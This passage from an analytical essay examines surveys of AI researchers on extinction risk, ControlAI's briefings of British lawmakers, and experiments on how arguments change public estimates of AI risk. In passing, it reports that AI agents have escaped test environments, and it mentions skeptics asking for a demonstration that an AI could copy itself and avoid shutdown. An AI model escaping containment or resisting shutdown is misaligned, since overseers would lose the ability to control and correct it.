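The second row shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The difference between the two means is larger than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 version of the survey had the same pattern. Experts seem to have made the same mistake as the people who judged Linda the bank teller. If a few extra words can double the median, 5 percent is not a precise measurement, but it does show that a typical respondent didn't consider the risk negligible.

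Critics also doubt that the respondents were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to the framing of the questions and to the survey's funding ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. One worry was that researchers who found the extinction questions silly might have quit partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that 95 percent of participants reached the final page. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least concerned, the median answer would still be 5 percent.

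That covers the people who started the survey but not those who never opened it. According to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, 15 percent of the researchers it reached responded. At least half of those who answered the main extinction question put the chance at 5 percent or more, so the survey shows only that about 7.5 percent of the researchers it reached, or one in thirteen, would give such an answer. Any broader conclusion depends on how similar the 85 percent who did not respond are to those who did.

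#### The survey in which 3 percent named existential risk

A University College London survey that made news in April 2026 seemed to find the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,260 usable responses from nearly 100,000 invited people who had published AI papers. Only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 categorized written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent).

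Karanam, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey can't show that, because a researcher may think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening and will certainly continue. Nearly 90 percent of the answers didn't mention malicious use either, but that doesn't mean AI researchers are unconcerned about criminals.

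The researchers who produced the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey also rated how much concern various dangers deserved. They ranked an everyday danger, false information, highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two groups were also similarly hopeful. Among the researchers, 68 percent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 87 percent of the London sample thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

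The 3.4 percent for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. Another 4 percent of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2 percent about very advanced AI, and 1 percent about humans losing power to it. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4 percent, about as many as malicious use. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some people who mention alignment are not thinking of extinction.

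O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The odd result about loss of control supports their argument. But asking for a single greatest worry also hides people's views, because it doesn't record what they worry about second.

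#### Newer surveys

The London researchers answered in the summer of 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. More recent surveys cover other kinds of disaster, so they can't show whether the 5 percent figure has changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert said 2 percent if AI progress is slow over the next few years, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

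*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has more alarming figures. The 272 experts it surveyed in late 2025 thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But its examples of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, so an expert could expect a catastrophe of this sort without imagining anything close to extinction.

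Some evidence suggests that researchers have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of participants in Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the change.

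The published figures are now so familiar that they seem to turn up in language models' answers. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 extinction question. Kauk warns that their answers probably echo the expert surveys in their training data and shouldn't count as further evidence.

### Persuading lawmakers to sign

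Scientists who warn about AI have the protection of speaking about their own subject, but most politicians know little about it. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, set out to get British lawmakers to express concern about extinction in public. Leticia García Martínez, who led the briefings, described the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). At that point, 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots now and then. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

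In her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), García Martínez reports giving 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 14 of them to staff alone. Forty-two percent of the briefings were with MPs or their staff, 35 percent with the House of Lords and 22 percent with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

When ControlAI showed its draft statement to some MPs and staff, they all gave the same advice: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez at times believed they were right. ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers from several parties had signed.

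#### How the briefings worked

García Martínez opened by handing lawmakers the 2023 statement and its list of signatories. She avoided starting with the claim that AI could cause extinction because a listener would ask how, and she didn't think an adviser from a small nonprofit had the authority to answer convincingly. Lawmakers read down the names, sometimes remarking on Bill Gates, and she then explained why the people building AI were worried about it. She also quoted the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who had said in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The scientists and executives who signed in 2023 had made it easier for a backbench MP to sign two years later.

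The text was also easier to sign than the advice suggested. Its opening sentence correctly reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The next part says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and the last asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A lawmaker could sign this without personally saying that AI might kill everyone. Their name would still appear beside the word "extinction", and journalists or opponents could have mocked them for it.

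People who agreed that there was a problem did not always know what to do about it. One lawmaker interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Ruth has the same difficulty. García Martínez responded by bringing up specific next steps earlier in the conversation.

#### Did support really spread by itself?

García Martínez describes three stages. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to be alone on the list. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some lawmakers got involved without any contact from ControlAI. The threshold model would predict this, since people who were waiting for others to join are reassured as the list grows.

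By ControlAI's own numbers, García Martínez had briefed about 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, and about a third of them, or roughly 24, had signed. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 on 5 May 2026.

| Period | Supporters at the end | New supporters per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to mid-May 2025 | about 24 | about 3 |
| Mid-May to December 2025 | just over 100 | about 11 |
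| December 2025 to early May 2026 | 125 | about 5 |

Support grew faster in 2025, as she says, but its growth then slowed, which doesn't fit her statement in early 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster". Growth perhaps slowed because the most willing lawmakers had already signed, or because the staff had turned to arranging debates. But she was also counting speeches and questions in Parliament, which did increase that winter.

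The figure of 125 comes from lgonza (2026) and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft, so this is not an independent evaluation, and nobody seems to have published one. Their data do give some evidence that support spread beyond the briefings. They counted just over 160 meetings and report that about 48.5 percent of lawmakers who hadn't already signed did so after one. That is at most about 80 signatures, so roughly 45 lawmakers must have signed without a meeting first.

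Colleagues may have persuaded those 45, but other influences are possible. ControlAI also asked for signatures by email, and people in Britain used its website to send more than 10,000 messages to politicians, though lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to those messages. García Martínez herself cites the outside influence of sexualised deepfakes, which had made some lawmakers doubt that existing laws were adequate, and of AI's visible changes to everyday life. The fastest period also included the October 2025 statement on superintelligence and the publicity around it.

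The success rate of the briefings rose from a third to nearly half, but the cause is unclear for similar reasons. Signing may have become more respectable, García Martínez may have become better at explaining the subject, or supporters may have introduced her to lawmakers who were already sympathetic. If ControlAI published the date of each signature and who had introduced whom, researchers could check whether new supporters tended to be close colleagues of earlier ones.

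How impressive ControlAI's campaign looks depends on the comparison. lgonza finds it among the fastest in recent British politics, although it had about three people working on it and started with no contacts in Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to win over 246 lawmakers. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters in Parliament are MPs. But the People's Pledge had a familiar subject, and public opinion and much of the press were on its side.

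#### From signatures to debates

In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates on the threat from superintelligent AI, one of them specifically about an international moratorium, and peers repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans. In March, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. ControlAI's work also led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, according to Andrea (2026), who testified there for the organisation.

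Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, who can raise a subject but can't decide policy. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between government ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Many of the 530 were probably routine, but ControlAI still had much less access to the people who make decisions.

### Are the warnings marketing?

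Some lawmakers told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment, which she calls a fair concern. Investors may want a share of a product that might overpower humanity. Companies may also want strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng made this accusation in October 2023, saying that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with AI that anyone can download for free. And a company whose chatbot invents facts or copies artists' work may prefer to discuss the distant future instead of those problems.

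O'Donovan and colleagues add that a few powerful people dominate the public debate, and that we should be skeptical of anyone who assesses a technology they have a financial stake in. On this view, extinction became a respectable subject because people whose interests it served had enough money and fame to make it respectable.

García Martínez replies that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google, and Bengio is a university professor. Some employees were prepared to give up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later let him keep them. His decision is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

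The timing also weakens the critics' argument that the warnings are marketing. Turing, Russell and Bostrom gave theirs before there was an AI industry of this kind to promote, and Altman wrote his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity ten months before OpenAI existed. The London survey found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the industry's staff were spreading fear to help sales.

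In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI systems. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest models. Its opposition weakens the critics' claim that the company wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, but fits their claim that it only wanted to sound responsible.

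In July 2026, employees of the leading companies made their own public appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, who wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge. With so many others signing, nobody took the kind of risk that Russell had taken in 2014.

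In the statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the statement's language "notably careful and slightly vague". A critic can say that the request would require no sacrifice from their employers. The employees' answer, in the statement, is that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

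When company leaders called for a slower pace that September, critics treated the idea both as an American trick against China and as a threat to America's lead, though it can hardly be both. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. President Trump blamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, as quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

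Anyone who distrusts the AI companies can ignore their executives' warnings about extinction, but still has to answer those from Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The executives' warnings are more believable when acting on them requires a sacrifice. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is a small example.

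## What happens when people are shown the arguments?

Nearly half of the British lawmakers who hadn't already signed ControlAI's statement did so after a briefing, but nobody recorded what they believed beforehand, so the signatures don't show whether the briefing changed their minds. Likewise, after Ruth and Dan listened to the same two-hour interview, Ruth put the risk at 60 percent and Dan put it at 1 percent, but nobody had asked for their estimates before the interview.

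Researchers can question the same people before and after they hear an argument. This is cheap, but people who have just heard a talk know which answer the speaker would like, and some people give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. Researchers can instead run a survey experiment, dividing people into groups at random, showing each group something different and comparing their answers. Careless answers should then affect every group about equally. The wish to please can still bias the results, because a group that has read a warning about AI has also been given a hint about what interests the researchers.

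### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes. One was whether AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

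Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. Their main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies keep developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

The two averages differ so much because people picked one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. Everyone who picked 40–60 percent counted as 50, and everyone who picked 60–80 counted as 70. The median is the middle answer, the 45th of 89 in order of size, so it either stays where it is or jumps to another midpoint. If 44 people had picked 60 percent or more before the talk, and one more person then moved from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range, the median would jump from 50 to 70, while the mean would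 rise by 20/89, or about 0.2 points.

The mean is therefore a better measure of how much the evening changed people's minds, though the ranges distort it too. Someone who went from 59 to 61 percent counts as having moved 20 points, and someone who went from 61 to 79 percent counts as not having moved.

Most people picked the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. How much they already knew made a large difference.

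| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Among those who had heard a little, nine people went up and nobody went down. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. The result for experts is much weaker, because only two of the ten moved. Both went down, which would happen by chance one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the counterarguments. That may be right, but chance alone could explain a change in two people.

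The groups gave similar estimates before the talk. Afterwards, the people who knew least gave higher estimates than the people who knew most. The newcomers may have heard one persuasive speaker and not yet heard the best replies to him. This is at least as likely as the explanation that they were catching up with an argument the others had already absorbed, because the others should then have started with higher estimates.

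The study's measure of familiarity is also flawed, because people reported only after the event how much they had known "before today". A person shaken by the talk might well decide that they had known very little, which would by itself produce some of the pattern in the table.

The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was about 50 percent before anyone spoke. Ninety-three percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so we can learn little from the rise to 96 percent, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. The study's two authors were the speaker and the moderator. These limits don't make the numbers wrong, but we shouldn't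 expect the same results from an audience that hadn't asked to hear the argument.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory tested people who had not sought out the subject. Its first study, in December 2022, used ten existing articles and videos, including a CNN interview segment about Stephen Hawking's warning and a *Vox* article that explains the argument in 500 words. The study recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people on Prolific, 50 for each item. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading or watching their item. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

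A second study in April 2023 tested seven new items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose for all seven items, by about 4 to 11 points. Participants' concern, rated from 0 to 10, also rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that people respond more to sources they trust. More than 80 percent of participants shown an item from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* had some trust in the source, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox News, and the Fox News items were the least effective at getting people to name AI as a possible cause of extinction. But participants' estimates of the probability don't fit this explanation well. The Fox News video raised them by about 8 points, as much as the article in *The Economist*. The biggest increase, 11 points, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which argued for shutting AI development down, but another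 *Time* article produced one of the smallest, 4 points. Readers presumably trusted the magazine equally, so the difference must come from the articles themselves or from chance, which matters a good deal with only 50 readers each.

Neither study had a control group of people who read about something else and then answered the same questions. Some results would look impressive even if nobody had changed their mind. In the first study, 40 percent of participants on average either added AI to their list of three likely causes of extinction or moved it higher. They had just read an article about AI causing extinction, so this may show only that they remembered the article.

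The tests were also run when the idea was new to most people. Far more people in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys now name AI unprompted than did then. If people new to the idea change their views most, as they did at Harvard, the same articles would probably have less effect on a similar sample today.

### How much of the movement is noise?

A casual poll gives some idea of what a control group would have shown. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling, with about 570 Americans in total. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the probability again.

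In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate of the risk, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 points from 24 percent. Reading that AI is dangerous gives few people a reason to think it safer, so most of the 15 percent were probably careless or had forgotten their first answer. If these errors raise as many estimates as they lower, they also account for 15 of the 20 percent who went up, which leaves about 5 percent whose estimates rose because of the argument.

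One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It was the third worst at raising their estimates, so people weren't answering entirely at random. Still, AI Impacts thought the decoy's results looked much like those of the real arguments.

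The argument that experts are worried did worst. This is surprising, because García Martínez began her briefings with a list of eminent signatories and thought it worked. A commenter on the poll offers a good explanation. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates, but the average participant had started at 24 percent, so anyone who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate. The same figure would have raised the estimate of a lawmaker who had never thought about the subject.

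Counterarguments made even more difference. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on balance. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried, but the speaker could answer them, and most of the audience already agreed with him. Newspaper readers usually see the arguments and counterarguments together, with nobody to settle the matter, so the first round may be the more realistic test. However, it was very small, and the people who saw counterarguments were a different sample from those who didn't.

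Studies report much larger effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds. In Wilson's pilot study, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people spent about three minutes reading a short text about AI risk and answering questions. Seventy-nine percent said the text had made them more concerned. Wilson takes this as confirmation that public concern is easy to influence. But he didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", with only one for "less". Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives, and people say that a text has made them more concerned partly to be polite. AI Impacts used similar texts, and only a fifth of its participants raised their estimates.

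### What random groups show

The best test of the argument itself is an experiment Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford, which she describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because it gets out of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from the danger to the efforts. The fourth group was the control.

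The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. The hopeful one seemed to increase it most, though the differences between the articles were small enough that they could be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

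So an article about AI risk can change what people say about it, even compared with a random control group. The change was limited, since more than nine in ten people who had just read an article solely about the danger still chose something lower than "extremely high". Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution because this was her first such study and she tested many things without firm predictions. She also used only one article of each kind, so something other than its tone could explain its effect. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the subject of the message rather than its tone. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* examined in 10,800 people whether one kind of worry crowds out another.

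Describing a danger at greater length seems to add little once people have heard of it. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking showed 403 Americans 16 worries about AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. A random half saw a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the rest also read a longer description with examples (Travis M., *Study Report*). The longer text on superintelligence describes a scenario in which a billion AIs work together, each smarter than any human, and ends with a warning that this could mean "the end of all life on earth".

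People who read the long descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be chance. Travis M. concludes that giving people more basic information is unlikely to change their minds much, but the result doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Both groups learned what the worries were, so the experiment measured the effect of extra detail, not the effect of hearing about the worries for the first time. The 0.14 is also an average over all 16 worries, most of which people had probably met in the news, so a long description might raise concern about superintelligence quite a lot even if it does nothing for deepfakes.

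Clearer Thinking also asked everyone about their general concern at the start and end of the study, to see whether going through 16 worries had raised it. When Travis M. discusses whether the study made people more concerned, he reports only the comparison between the long and short descriptions. The before-and-after answers would be worth publishing, because they would help show whether hearing about the worries at all makes a difference.

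### Does it help to say that AI is coming soon?

Many people who reject the statement on extinction say that AI is not a threat yet, and advocates often answer that it could be one within a few years. According to the theory of psychological distance, this answer should alarm people, since a danger in 2026 is closer than one in 2060.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three randomly assigned groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace a wide range of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group saw no date. Everyone then said when they thought AI would take over their own job and other people's, how worried they were about it, and whether they supported policies such as job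 retraining or a universal basic income.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) found that forecasts with shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they were more concerned than the control group, but their views on policy were the same.

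When each group was compared with the control group separately, only the people who read about 2060 were significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest, in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), that a distant date may have been easier to believe. This is plausible, but an effect can be just large enough to count as significant in one group and just too small in another, even when the two groups barely differ. The safer conclusion is that moving the date by 34 years made little difference to how alarmed people were.

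This suggests that naming an early date does little to persuade people. Participants in the experiment who were told a date didn't necessarily believe it, and they only slightly changed their own expectations of when AI would take over jobs. They had no particular reason to trust the forecast, and those who were unmoved by the 2026 date have turned out to be largely right, since AI has had no large effect on employment so far. An advocate who relies on an early date therefore has little to gain, and will lose credibility if the date is wrong.

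But the experiment doesn't show that timelines are unimportant to people. Menon and Zhang gave participants a forecast without any evidence for it. Someone who has watched METR's time horizons double, or seen AI take over part of their own work, might come to believe in an early date and worry accordingly. The forecast was also about jobs, which many people already expected to be at risk. Nobody seems to have compared how people react to a claim that AI could end humanity within two years and to the same claim about 2060. The earlier date might frighten people more, or sound so implausible that they would stop listening.

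### Making a distant risk feel close

A story about the reader's own life might make a danger feel closer, even if a date doesn't. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program built for this. A person answers questions about their circumstances, and the program uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which some policy problem affects them. The person continues the story, and when they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

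In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 Americans, one group spent about six minutes using a program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. Another group read a professionally written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third used the same program as the first to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A similar experiment with 894 people dealt with a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

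The table shows how much more the personal story moved people than each alternative did, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote their own story felt closer to the problem than about 64 percent of those who read the professional one, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

| | Science funding | Satellites |
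|---|---|---|
| Feels closer, compared with the written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Supports the policy, compared with the written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Supports the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

People came to feel closer to both problems by about the same amount, but support for action rose a good deal for satellites and hardly at all for science funding. The ordinary written stories changed policy views even less. They made people feel roughly half a standard deviation closer to the problem than unrelated writing did, but their effect on support was about 0.13 for satellites and slightly below zero for science funding. A story can evidently make a danger feel real without changing what people want the government to do.

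Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the satellites to produce larger effects, because science funding is a more polarising subject. They changed how they measured support between the two experiments, from two questions to seven finer ones, which could account for some of the difference. People who knew little about science funding moved more, by 0.32 compared with the written story, while those who knew more barely moved. But familiarity probably doesn't explain why the results for the two subjects differed, because almost half of the participants knew little about the subject in both experiments.

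Neither experiment was about AI, and people could respond to arguments about AI risk as they did in either one. Most people know little about AI risk, which makes it like satellite security, but liberals and conservatives have begun to disagree about it, which makes it more like science funding. It is also harder to turn into a personal story. Ruth, who spends her days arranging appointments, can easily imagine waiting 14 months for one. She would find it much harder to write about the week people lost control of AI, because she doesn't know what she would see from the front desk.

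### Who moves, and by how much

Dan might say that all these studies gave people too little time. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them argue for eight weeks. The worried participants were all specialists, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) reports that the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

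The table shows their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 alongside the earlier before-and-after results. The questions differ, so the sizes of the changes are easier to compare than the levels.

| What people got | Who they were | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talk and discussion of about an hour | 89 attendees at Harvard | 50.5% (mean) | 56.9% |
| One article or video | 500 Americans and Dutch people | 13.5% (mean) | 20.3% |
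| One short argument | About 500 Americans | 24% (mean) | About 25% |
| Eight weeks of debate | 11 skeptics | 0.10% (median) | 0.12% |
| Eight weeks of debate | 11 worried specialists | 25% (median) | 20% |

The skeptics read and argued far more than anyone else in the table but hardly changed their estimates. The worried specialists' estimates fell, though not mainly because of the skeptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

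Jhrosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to broader habits of thought. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out. Given the skeptics' distrust, another long theoretical argument was unlikely to shift their views much. They said they would respond to a demonstration, such as a test showing that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. AI agents have since escaped from test environments, so it would be interesting to ask the same 22 people again.

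Many of the skeptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Dan, who also puts the risk at 1 percent, could agree to quite a lot of caution without changing that estimate.

The people who change their views are mostly those who haven't thought about the subject before. Their views changed most at Harvard and in the As-If Machine experiments, while almost none of the skeptics changed theirs. The average change is typically a few percentage points, but most people don't change their views and a minority change them a lot. Ruth, who went from hardly thinking about AI to 60 percent in an afternoon, is in that minority.

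Newcomers may change their minds easily because they are learning something, or because they have no firm opinion to defend and will follow whoever spoke last. At Harvard they also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take rising confidence as a sign that people had changed their beliefs. It could also be a warning, since hearing the case for an hour rarely justifies being much surer about the future of humanity. One test would be to have the same newcomers hear an equally good speaker argue the other side a week later. If their estimates dropped straight back, they had been following the speaker.

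### Does the effect last?

The Harvard survey took place on a single evening, and the Existential Risk Observatory looked only at short-term effects. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, the 6.8-point gain from an article or video would shrink to about 3.4. But that research was not about AI, and an opinion on a subject people rarely think about could fade faster, or grow if they keep seeing it in the news.

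Worry about AI dipped in YouGov's polls after the alarm of early 2023, which may mean that the effect of warnings wears off. But the polls can't show whether the people who stopped worrying had read the warnings.

The only follow-up after several months was with AI researchers. Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them individually in February and March 2022 about the arguments that very capable AI might fail to do what its designers intend and might resist being switched off. Five to six months later, Gates wrote to ask what effect the interviews had had. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51 percent described a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15 percent had done something new at work as a result.

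*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied, an unusually high rate for a survey, so the replies didn't come only from enthusiasts. It also finds some sign that the interview had more lasting effects on researchers who were new to the subject. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused these effects.

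Gates's evidence is weak because it relies on asking people whether the interview had affected them. Wilson did the same, and his 79 percent is hard to believe. The researchers in Gates's study were replying to the person who had interviewed them, and half a year later few of them could have remembered exactly what they thought before. A "lasting effect" could also mean that someone had become more confident that the worry was mistaken. The 15 percent who did something at work are more convincing, though some of them may have only read a paper. A long private conversation with an expert in one's own field is also very different from an article that a stranger is paid to read.

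To measure persistence properly, researchers would randomly assign people to read about AI risk or about something else, and question both groups that day, a month later and a year later. The later surveys should look unrelated to the first, so that participants don't guess which answer the researchers want. To detect a remaining difference of 3 points, the study would need about 1,100 people in each group still answering after a year, because people's estimates vary widely, with a standard deviation of perhaps 25 points.

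The group that read about something else would be essential for working out why a change in opinion lasted, because its members never heard the interview. Ruth has read a good deal about AI since the interview, partly because it made her notice the subject. If a researcher called her next year and found her still at 60 percent, the cause could be the two hours she spent listening, her later reading, or a year in which everybody became more worried.

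## How does awareness spread through a whole population?

Experiments with articles and talks have reached a few thousand people, many of them paid to take part. Far more people picked up the idea without researchers' help. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans naming AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7 to 34 percent in under four years. Even if the nationwide rise was only half as large, that would be more than 30 million adults. They could have got the idea from the news, from people they know or from using AI themselves.

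### Four possible routes

News coverage is the most obvious way awareness could spread. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with how much news coverage each issue received. The correlation was above 0.9. They called this effect agenda setting, meaning that people who keep seeing a subject in the news come to think it is important, whatever they conclude about it.

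The correlation can't show whether editors were influencing their readers or responding to them. Gary King and colleagues avoided this problem by persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. They reported in 2017 that the articles produced extra Twitter posts over the next week equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's total on the subject.

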